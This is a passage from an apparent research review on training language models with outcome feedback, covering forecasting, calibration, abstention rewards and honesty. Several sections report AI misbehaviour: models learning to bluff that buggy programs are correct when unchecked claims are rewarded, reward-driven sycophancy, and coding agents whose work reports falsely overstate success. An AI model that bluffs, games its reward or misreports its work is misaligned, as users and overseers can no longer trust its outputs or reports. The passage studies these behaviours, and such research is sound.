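| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

The predictor performed just as well when it was transferred between similar sets of factual questions. When it was moved from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, to Humanity's Last Exam, it still ranked answers as well as before, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.50, presumably because its predictions still reflected MMLU-Pro's much higher success rate. Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved a model's self-estimates from trivia to arithmetic.

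GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require planning and several tools, is the most realistic test. A predictor trained on the other seven sets had the lowest ECE on GAIA, but its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

HTC learned from one attempt per question, so these results don't show whether it detects hard questions or failing attempts. They also don't show whether the agent could have made the same estimate, because the predictor reads token probabilities that the agent doesn't see as text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates coding agents' success from the network's internal activity and compares this approach with HTC, among other methods.

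### A comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained agents on the same traces with and without their outcomes, kept everything else the same, and compared the agents' confidence. Work on supervised training with execution-checked traces usually reports whether agents' task performance improves. To produce such traces, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, automatically built sequences of tool calls, ran them, kept the 2,587 that worked and discarded 616 that didn't. They then had language models write matching tasks and answers.

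Such traces have an outcome only in the narrow sense that a check confirmed the tool calls ran. The check doesn't show whether the model in training could have chosen those calls. Because the failures have been removed, a model trained on these traces could learn the same false certainty as the imitator with the two boxes.

After fine-tuning, Ouajdi and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model gave a final answer on 86% of tasks, up from 54%, while the share of reference numbers it got right rose only from 6% to 8%. They didn't measure the model's confidence, but this result is a reason to do so.

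In another recent experiment, *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict whether each attempt will succeed before a checker grades it. Attempts with a wrong prediction then count more in training, although the prediction itself earns no reward. Late in training on science questions, 34% of the attempts that the model expected to succeed failed under the ordinary method, compared with 21% to 25% under the new one. Giving extra weight to all failures, whatever the model had predicted, resulted in 25%, so most of the benefit may come from emphasising failures. All these runs used outcomes, so the experiment can't measure the effect of adding outcomes to training.

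A direct test could start with many attempts by one model, including successes and failures at the same tasks. Copies of that model would train on the same traces with ordinary next-token loss. Each trace would end with the word "succeeded" or "failed", and the copies' training data would differ only in how often that word was correct.

| Final word | What the copy can learn about success |
|---|---|
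| The true result | The base rate, which tasks are hard, and which attempts go wrong |
| True results shuffled among attempts at the same task | The base rate and which tasks are hard |
| True results shuffled among all attempts | The base rate only |

Shuffling avoids the formatting problem that spoiled the WebShop control, because every copy would be trained to write the same words equally often. At test time, the researchers would stop new attempts at several points and measure each copy's confidence as the probability it gave to "succeeded". If the first two copies had the same within-task AUROC, the model would have learned nothing about individual attempts from the outcome labels.

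More copies could vary the other differences one at a time. One would train on another model's attempts at the same tasks with their true results, and another on an equal amount of human writing about those tasks. A third would keep the true results but be trained with a reward based on its stated confidence. Every copy would get the same few labelled examples in its prompt, to show the one trained on human writing how to answer.

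Suitable recordings may already exist. One of the collections Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed contains about 80,000 programming attempts by three Llama-3 models, ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. In 926 cases, the same model solved a task in one attempt and failed it in another. Researchers could train one copy of the smallest model on its own attempts and another on the largest model's, at a cost a university laboratory could afford. Repeating the training several times for each copy would show how much of any difference between them is due to chance.

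## Training on real-world events that resolve later

A model that answers a trivia question or mathematics problem correctly may have seen the answer in its training text. Forecasting can rule this out. If a model estimates on 1 June who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July, no text from before 1 June contains the answer, so the model can't have memorised it and a search can't find it. After 17 July, anyone can check the forecast. This works only if nothing from after the forecast date reaches the model, which is hard to ensure.

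### From a frozen date to a score

Waiting weeks for each event would make training very slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, note that there is no need to wait, because everything that happens after a model's training text ends is in the future as far as the model is concerned. Researchers can therefore train it on questions whose answers they already know:

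1. Pick a question and a forecast date, and collect only news published before that date.
2. Have the model write several chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
3. Look up what happened.
4. Score each probability with a proper scoring rule.
5. Make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, then move to the next question.

This differs from next-token training on static text in all four respects. The model trains on its own reasoning, the outcomes are known, the loss is a reward, and the reward scores confidence. Unlike the label of an ordinary trace, the label on a yes-or-no question records what happened in the world and would be the same whoever made the forecast. Rewards based only on squared error or the log score led Tan and colleagues' models to answer wrongly on purpose, but both are safe here because the model can't make the event fail and so gains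 nothing by giving up.

### What one outcome can teach

Suppose the available news supports a 70% chance that an event will happen. If it happens, a 90% forecast gets a better Brier score than a 70% forecast (0.01 versus 0.09, where lower is better). The overconfident forecast therefore scores better seven times out of ten. Its average score is worse only because it does much worse in the other three cases (0.81 versus 0.49).

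Small errors take many questions to detect. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% beats a forecast of 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better forecaster's lead would take roughly 340 independent questions to reach two standard errors. Sampling more forecasts per question doesn't help, because they all share one outcome.

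The table shows what happens in training if the model makes four forecasts for this event. Each forecast's reward is minus its squared error. The first three columns of numbers give each forecast's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The last column also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average at a 70% chance | Average after dividing |
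|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Dividing by the spread of the four rewards raises the forecast that training favours on average from 70% to 90%. When the event happens, the rewards are close together, so dividing by their small spread magnifies the push toward high forecasts. The rewards are far apart when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

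*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identified this flaw. Models that learned to predict random yes-or-no outcomes with GRPO became highly overconfident, while models trained with PPO or RLOO on the same log-score reward were well calibrated. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division makes training aim for a distorted probability. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$, it is approximately

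$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen. In the example, the target is 87% instead of 70%. The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence, because it depends on which outcome spreads the rewards more.

Even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, it can train a model toward the wrong confidence level if the algorithm rescales it, which complicates the case for scoring confidence.

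### A 14B model trained on prediction markets

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date when the market was open. The reward was minus the squared error of its forecast.

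The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let it learn the answers. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cut this to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such output and for missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward instead of standardising it. In later runs they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

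The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, with generated questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division, with generated questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| o1, a larger OpenAI reasoning model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
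| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model, but its lead over o1 is less certain. The combined ReMax forecasts beat o1 by a statistically significant 0.011, but the comparison is uneven because o1's forecasts were not combined. The GRPO model's lead of 0.010 is not statistically significant. Market prices were far more accurate than any of the models.

Most of the gain in Brier score probably came from better discrimination, and little from better calibration. If the untrained model's confidence had been off by 0.089 in every bin, correcting it completely would have lowered its Brier score by only 0.008, but the score fell by 0.025. Correcting uneven errors with the same average size would have lowered it more.

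Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on every test question. The ReMax forecasts made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Almost all the ReMax profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%. Betting against confident markets did no better than chance. The untrained model also made money, so a profit in this simulation isn't strong evidence of what training added.

### Training on generated questions

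Lightning Rod Labs, the company that generated the extra questions, later published a simpler version of the method. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business. The reward was the log score, with probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the score stayed finite. A separate language model with access to later news determined how each event had turned out. The test sets were 500 more generated questions and 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

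| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Before training, the model was barely better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. By the same rough calculation as before, better calibration could explain about half of the improvement on each test, and better discrimination would explain the rest. Neither this study nor the earlier one tried the simplest alternative, fitting a recalibration curve to the untrained model's forecasts using the same outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the fall in ECE required retraining.

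The paper acknowledges that maximising its expected reward amounts to maximising the likelihood of the outcomes given the earlier news. Supervised training could pursue the same goal by having the model predict "yes" or "no" from the news, without reasoning. Reinforcement learning also trains the reasoning. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues had tried an intermediate method, using outcomes to select the model's better forecasts and then applying supervised fine-tuning to the reasoning behind them. Comparing all three methods on the same questions would show whether the choice of loss matters or only the use of outcomes does.

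Some of the test events in *Future-as-Label* could be in Qwen3's original training text. The paper tests forecasts made from February 2025 onward and assumes that Qwen3's knowledge ends before the events it was trained to forecast resolved. But Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and was released in April 2025. The model scored poorly before it was trained to forecast, which suggests that it couldn't readily recall the test events, though that training might have taught it to use such memories.

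### Open-ended questions

Bad reasoning has a good chance of being rewarded on a yes-or-no question. To reduce this noise, Chandak and colleagues trained on questions with many possible answers, such as who will win an election or which country will face a new tariff. The model proposes an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. Here the label does depend on what the model did, as in an ordinary trace.

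A language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left 52,183. The filtering mattered because over 40% of the questions chosen for quality still contained the answer in their wording. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

The researchers compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B. Rewarding only correct answers produced confidence that scored worse than saying 0% every time. Scoring confidence is meant to fix this failure, which also occurs here, where the model can't look up or memorise the answer. RLCR, Damani and colleagues' reward, improved accuracy and calibration, but the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a point for a right answer reduced these answers to about 4% of questions and gave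 the best accuracy.

On hard questions, RLCR rewards an honest guess hardly more on average than giving up, and the extra point restores the incentive to try. The combined reward is identical to the margin-separated reward of Xuan and colleagues with both weights set to 1. The two groups found the same weakness in RLCR, one with search agents and the other with forecasts.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. It correctly answered about 33% of 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that weren't in the training data. Its combined score for accuracy and calibration was better than that of gpt-oss-120B, a much larger OpenAI model.

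Snapshots from training show the model becoming less confident on a question it never got right. Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, it first answered South Korea with 85% confidence because one retrieved article linked South Korea's exports to a 25% tariff. Midway through training, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence. Later it answered China with 30% confidence, citing the lack of any article confirming a new announcement. The correct answer was India, but the lower confidence reduced the model's penalty from 0.72 to 0.09.

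After training, the model's forecasts for "A and B" agreed better with its forecasts for A and for B. But the probabilities it gave to an event happening and to the same event not happening became less consistent, with violations up by 46% on one measure.

### Calibration outside forecasting

OpenForecaster-8B also became better calibrated on questions that have nothing to do with the future, which is the most important result for this dispute. Chandak and colleagues tested it without retrieved articles and found improved calibration on SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science) and MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge). An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. The researchers suggest using the stated probability to decide when to abstain, for instance by replacing any answer with a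 probability below 10% with "I do not know".

However, a model that gets only a third of its forecasts right may simply have become more cautious about everything, which would also help on SimpleQA. A rise in AUROC would be stronger evidence of transfer.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests a limit on this transfer. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended questions, or 10,000 of each, then tested them on open-ended questions. Higher scores were better, and a model that always stated 0% confidence would score 0. Before this training, the model scored −0.009. Open-ended training raised the score to 0.086 and the mixture raised it to 0.065, but yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training alone also didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

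So the skill transferred more easily from news to science than from one question format to another. One explanation is that open-ended questions, such as those in SimpleQA, require the probability that the model's own answer is correct, while yes-or-no questions require the probability of an event. If so, a model learns to judge its answers mainly from feedback on those answers, as we would expect from the argument for learning from one's own results. The two sets of questions also came from different sources, Forbes articles and a prediction market, so the format may not be the only cause.

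People show a similar pattern. American weather forecasters have attached probabilities to rain since the 1960s, and studies found their forecasts very well calibrated, though they also have good computer models and see the result within about a day. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested feedback more directly in *Training for Calibration* (1980). Volunteers made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Such quick learning suggests that the volunteers mostly adjusted how they used the numbers, since one session is too short to learn much about the subject matter.

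### Agents that look for their own evidence

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the news that the model read. Two papers from October 2026 let the model search for itself during training. A forecast can then be poor because the agent found the wrong evidence or because it misjudged what it found, and Ye and colleagues show that the expected loss splits into exactly these two parts. With squared error on a yes-or-no question, it is

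$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - q_H)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(q_H - p)^2\right]$$

where $q$ is the best forecast given all the news available on that date, $q_H$ is the best forecast given only what the agent found, and $p$ is the forecast it reports. They call the first term the information gap and the second the reporting gap.

Suppose an agent finds the same few articles in two equally common situations. The full news archive supports an 80% chance in one and 40% in the other, so the articles alone support 60%. Both figures differ from 60% by 20 percentage points, so the information gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the agent reports 90%, the reporting gap is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. An agent that reported 60% would be perfectly calibrated but could still improve its forecasts by searching better.

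Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events. The agent searched a dated news archive, read articles, ran calculations and made forecasts at several dates before each event resolved. Its Brier score, summed over all the options of a question, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Assigning equal probability to every option would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. The researchers swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both the model's searches and the probabilities it reported. Forecasting at several dates worked better than forecasting at one, though the 3,965 dated tasks cover only 1,028 independent outcomes.

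In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. When no model could see market prices, the agent nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 on 265 questions. They claim that the agent beat Opus and three other commercial models, though they also call the result a near tie at one point and report no interval for the difference. If the two models' scores typically differed by 0.1 on a question, chance alone would move the average difference by about 0.006, which is more than the 0.002 gap between them.

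Both scores are also worse than 0.25, so always saying 50% would have beaten every model in the comparison. The market prices scored 0.189, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which the market was undecided, with prices between 10% and 90%.

The gain in calibration is more convincing. ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, though the two figures may not be directly comparable, because ECE covers only submitted forecasts and the untrained agent submitted one on only 79% of questions, compared with nearly 100% after training. The paper attributes the improvement to learning how to search, but ECE fell at least as much, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a version with search switched off. The agent seems to have learned mostly to report better probabilities from whatever evidence it had.

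How much training improves a model's forecasts depends partly on the evidence the model is given. Afifi and colleagues cite a study by Jeen and colleagues (2026) in which training raised a model's forecasting score by 7 points when the prompt included background research and by 3 when it didn't.

### Leaked answers

Information from after the forecast date can leak to a model through the material it reads or through its training text (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*). Search engines are a common source of the first kind of leak. Filtering results by date isn't enough, because websites update articles after publication and a search engine may rank pages using what people later found important. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and retrieved only articles from at least a month before each question resolved.

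The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a researcher in 2025 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", nearly all of them will have the answer "yes", because a "yes" can resolve early but a "no" usually can't resolve until 2030. A model could learn to answer "yes" to such questions and look like a good forecaster. Turtel's 2025 study avoided this problem in its test set by using only questions that had originally been due to close by the time they were collected. The researchers also had another model flag headlines that revealed later events, but they took both precautions only with the test set.

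Leaked answers make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines several papers that claim language models match or beat the best human forecasters. It treats such claims as inconclusive when the models were tested on questions that had already resolved, and it calls for live tournaments instead. One of the claims rests on a model's Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. Before the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

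### Borrowed prices and lucky guesses

A model that sees market prices can get good scores by copying them, so its confidence may be well calibrated but reflect the crowd's judgement rather than its own. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, every model's forecasts moved close to the crowd's, and none reliably beat them. Hiding the price worsened Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and about 0.04 for the smaller one, several times the effect of training. A comparison between models can therefore depend mostly on which of them saw the price.

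Rewards can also reinforce reasoning that was lucky. Afifi and colleagues published a run from 11 June 2026 in which their agent estimated the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The agent lowered its estimate from 15% to 8% after finding old articles about sanctions, then raised it to 75% after finding a report that the two countries were negotiating. When it read that the talks went through intermediaries, it settled on 20%. No meeting took place, so the final forecast had a Brier score of 0.04. If the agent had stopped at 8%, unaware of the negotiations, it would have scored 0.006. In training, the less informed attempt would have received the higher reward. Such luck averages out over many questions for the probabilities, but the reward does not directly measure the quality of the written reasoning.

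*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting and found that its written reasoning may not reflect the evidence it relied on. Probes that read the network's internal activity gave much better calibrated forecasts than the model's written probabilities. This suggests that even after training on outcomes, a model's written probability can leave out useful information in the network.

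Several of these researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Three of the five researchers behind Turtel's 2025 paper and all four behind *Future-as-Label* work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the later paper promotes the company's data-generation platform. Afifi and colleagues work at the company Future Principle and received computing credits from the firm whose training service they used. Most of *ALPHABET*'s authors work at Amazon. The *Future-as-Label* team has released its data and model, so others can check its scores. Chandak and colleagues, who work at academic institutes, independently found that rewards based on the Brier score improve forecasts, so the main finding doesn't depend on any one company.

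## Does outcome feedback make models more honest?

Honesty covers several behaviours, and training can improve one without the others. A model can abstain when unsure, state what its evidence supports, and report truthfully what it did. Suppose a coding agent has evidence that its median function fails on an empty list. It could decline to submit the function, warn that the function probably fails, or admit that it never tested that case. An agent that has learned to decline doubtful tasks may still claim to have run tests it skipped.

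### Rewards for "I don't know"

Rewarding only correctness gives a model no reason to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that models trained with such a reward declined fewer unanswerable mathematics problems. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. They compared this with a reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and errors. If a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the comparison reward scores every attempt the same and provides no training signal, while the three-way reward makes abstaining more likely.

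The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, abstaining earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Both GRPO versions used the model's own answers and known outcomes, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the reward treats abstention. The three-way reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. Abstaining equally often but at random would have reduced right answers by about 14 points, so the model had learned something about which answers to withhold.

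The model also abstained more often when abstaining earned a higher reward. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for "I don't know", which made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best truthfulness score. But that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0, so the comparison favours that choice.

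Outcome labels worked less well with supervised training. For their version of R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and trained the model to say "I don't know" if none was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model declined to answer 91.3% of the time, although it had solved 83.0% of the problems before this training. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Both methods trained the model on graded samples of its own answers, so outcome labels alone didn't guarantee sensible abstention on a new subject.

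### When "correct" pays without proof

A failing test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it is correct. Training that rewards the verdict "correct" will therefore sometimes reward a false claim. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to claim that faulty programs are correct, which they call bluffing.

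Take the one-line median function from the forum post, which fails on lists of even length. An honest model answers "buggy" and names an input on which the function fails. A checker tries that input and pays $r$ if it exposes the bug and nothing if it doesn't. The answer "correct" earns $b$ without any check. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, reporting the bug pays more on average when

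$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Suppose $p = 0.6$ and $r = 1$. If answering "correct" earns 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the honest answer earns more, at 0.6 against 0.5. If answering "correct" earns 0.8, the ratio is 0.75 and the bluff earns more. To earn the reward, the model must prove the bug as well as recognise it. A model that is worse at proving bugs therefore has more to gain from bluffing, even if it recognises them just as well.

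Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides code, they used logic problems in Datalog, a simple rule language, where the task was to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts. A checker could verify either answer, but they rewarded an unproved "it follows" to imitate the situation in code. In a third setting, grade-school mathematics, "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward, so the dishonest option was to falsely claim ignorance.

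A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items, and collapsed if the model gave it on 20% or fewer. The table includes only ratios at which every run collapsed or every run survived, and gives the ones closest to the threshold for each starting model.

| Task and starting model | $p$ before training | All collapse at | All survive at |
|---|---|---|---|
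| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after practice with a strict checker | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after practice with a strict checker | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. This makes one success rate measured before training a useful predictor, but most of these limits are based on one or two runs, and the code results leave a wide gap around the threshold. The rule is also for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average reward. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold.

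An average success rate can also hide differences between questions. In the *TruthRL* experiment without retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model was right on 47% of the CRAG questions it answered, below the break-even point of 50%. After training with the three-way reward, it still answered 55% of the questions and was right on 70% of those. A model that can tell which questions are easier for it doesn't have to abstain on everything, although the standard GRPO that Wei and colleagues used may also have shifted the threshold.

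### Correct programs and the early dip

In the code experiments, half the programs were correct, and training on them made the verdict "correct" more likely everywhere, including on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to the rule. A training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted toward programs that still get both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs. This pull weakens once the model consistently gives those programs the right verdict, so a run slightly above the simple threshold can become less honest at first and then recover.

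With the ratio at 1.25, the Qwen coder identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten training steps. It identified 92% when the researchers trained it only on buggy programs, which removed the pull toward calling programs correct. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, though it had called 80% of them correct before training.

Paying more for confirmed bugs had a similar cost. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy:

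| Model | Correct programs recognised, before | After, ratio 2 | After, ratio 3 | Bugs recognised, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% | 87% |

At a ratio of 3, the verdict "buggy" earned more reward, so the models increasingly gave it regardless of the program. Anyone who measured honesty only on buggy programs would therefore have preferred this ratio.

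### A control that pays at random

To test whether checking the answers mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards. They rewarded an honest verdict with probability $p$, the model's success rate before training, whether or not the proof was valid. The random rewards initially had the same average as the checker's. Bottman and Oblomkov also kept the algorithm, the size of the rewards and the source of the behaviour the model learned from the same, so they removed only the link between the reward and the actual result.

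On the logic problems with two-level proofs and a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest, then recovered, ending at 68% to 85%. Every lottery run collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. A difference in survival this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

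The checker helped because it improved the model's proofs. In the four runs that recovered, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.865, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. The race in the title is for the model to get better at proving the honest verdict before bluffs crowd it out. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid proofs alike, so it did not favour better proofs. Real outcomes thus made the model more honest by making honest verdicts earn more reward, although honesty itself was not rewarded.

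The order of rewards can also matter. On the harder logic problems, three runs that started at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%. When the researchers first trained the model with rewards for valid proofs only, it stayed at least 67% honest after they switched to the rewards used in those three runs. The initial training had raised its success rate enough to bring the ratio to 1.07. During that training, when unproved claims received no reward, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. Correctness rewards led to bluffing only when unchecked claims were also rewarded.

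### What a bluffing model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether collapsed models had lost the ability to tell which conclusions follow from the facts. They fitted a linear probe to the network's internal activity before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models on the easier logic problems. The probe still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

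The models therefore still represented the distinction while giving nearly everything the same verdict, which supports calling the behaviour bluffing. But the probe's scores had also shifted. At its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the false conclusions as true, in line with the models' new answers. It still tended to score true conclusions above false ones, much as a model's confidence can have a good AUROC despite a poor ECE. The probe can't show whether a model privately held the opposite view, and the test covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

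### Stated confidence and the model's own samples

Comparing a model's words with its own behaviour is a more direct way to train it to state what its evidence supports. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) scored a model's written confidence in each sentence against the agreement among its samples. If nine in ten samples support a sentence, the model should express roughly 90% confidence, whether or not the sentence is true.

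Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to judge how well its confidence numbers match its samples. Write $F_{\text{gold}}$ for the share of sentences where the two are close and $F_{\text{pred}}$ for the model's estimate of that share. The accuracy of the estimate is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by $1 + Z$. If four of five sentences match and the model predicts that half will, $Z$ is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. A perfect estimate would make it 2. An error in the model's self-judgement therefore changes the training signal only slightly unless the error is large.

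The table compares RLMF with the same reward without this multiplier. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reward | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reward | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
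| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models' confidence more faithful to their samples, but on Llama it gave a worse Brier score than the ordinary reward, so stating one's evidence can conflict with being right. The gain of "up to 63%" that Liu and colleagues report comes from Qwen, whereas Llama gained 9%. The reward includes smaller terms for correctness and calibration, which depend on outcomes, but the new feedback does not. It would give the highest score to a model that makes the same mistake in every sample and claims certainty.

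Sahoo (2026) took the opposite approach in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, testing whether training a model to contradict its evidence harms its calibration. He used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with extra reward for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. The 95% intervals largely overlap (0.075 to 0.126 and 0.082 to 0.135) and the p-value is 0.38, so the experiment doesn't support the title's claim of a collapse.

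Sahoo also argues that recalibration leaves some damage unrepaired, because the sycophantic model's ECE afterwards was 0.042, against 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. But the original model's ECE was 0.060, higher than both. The study rewarded agreement with an error, not correct answers, so even a clear effect would have been weak evidence about outcome feedback.

### False accounts of finished work

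Unlike reports of its beliefs, an agent's reports of its own actions can be checked against a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with such logs. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. In a separate set of disputed claims that the agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated success.

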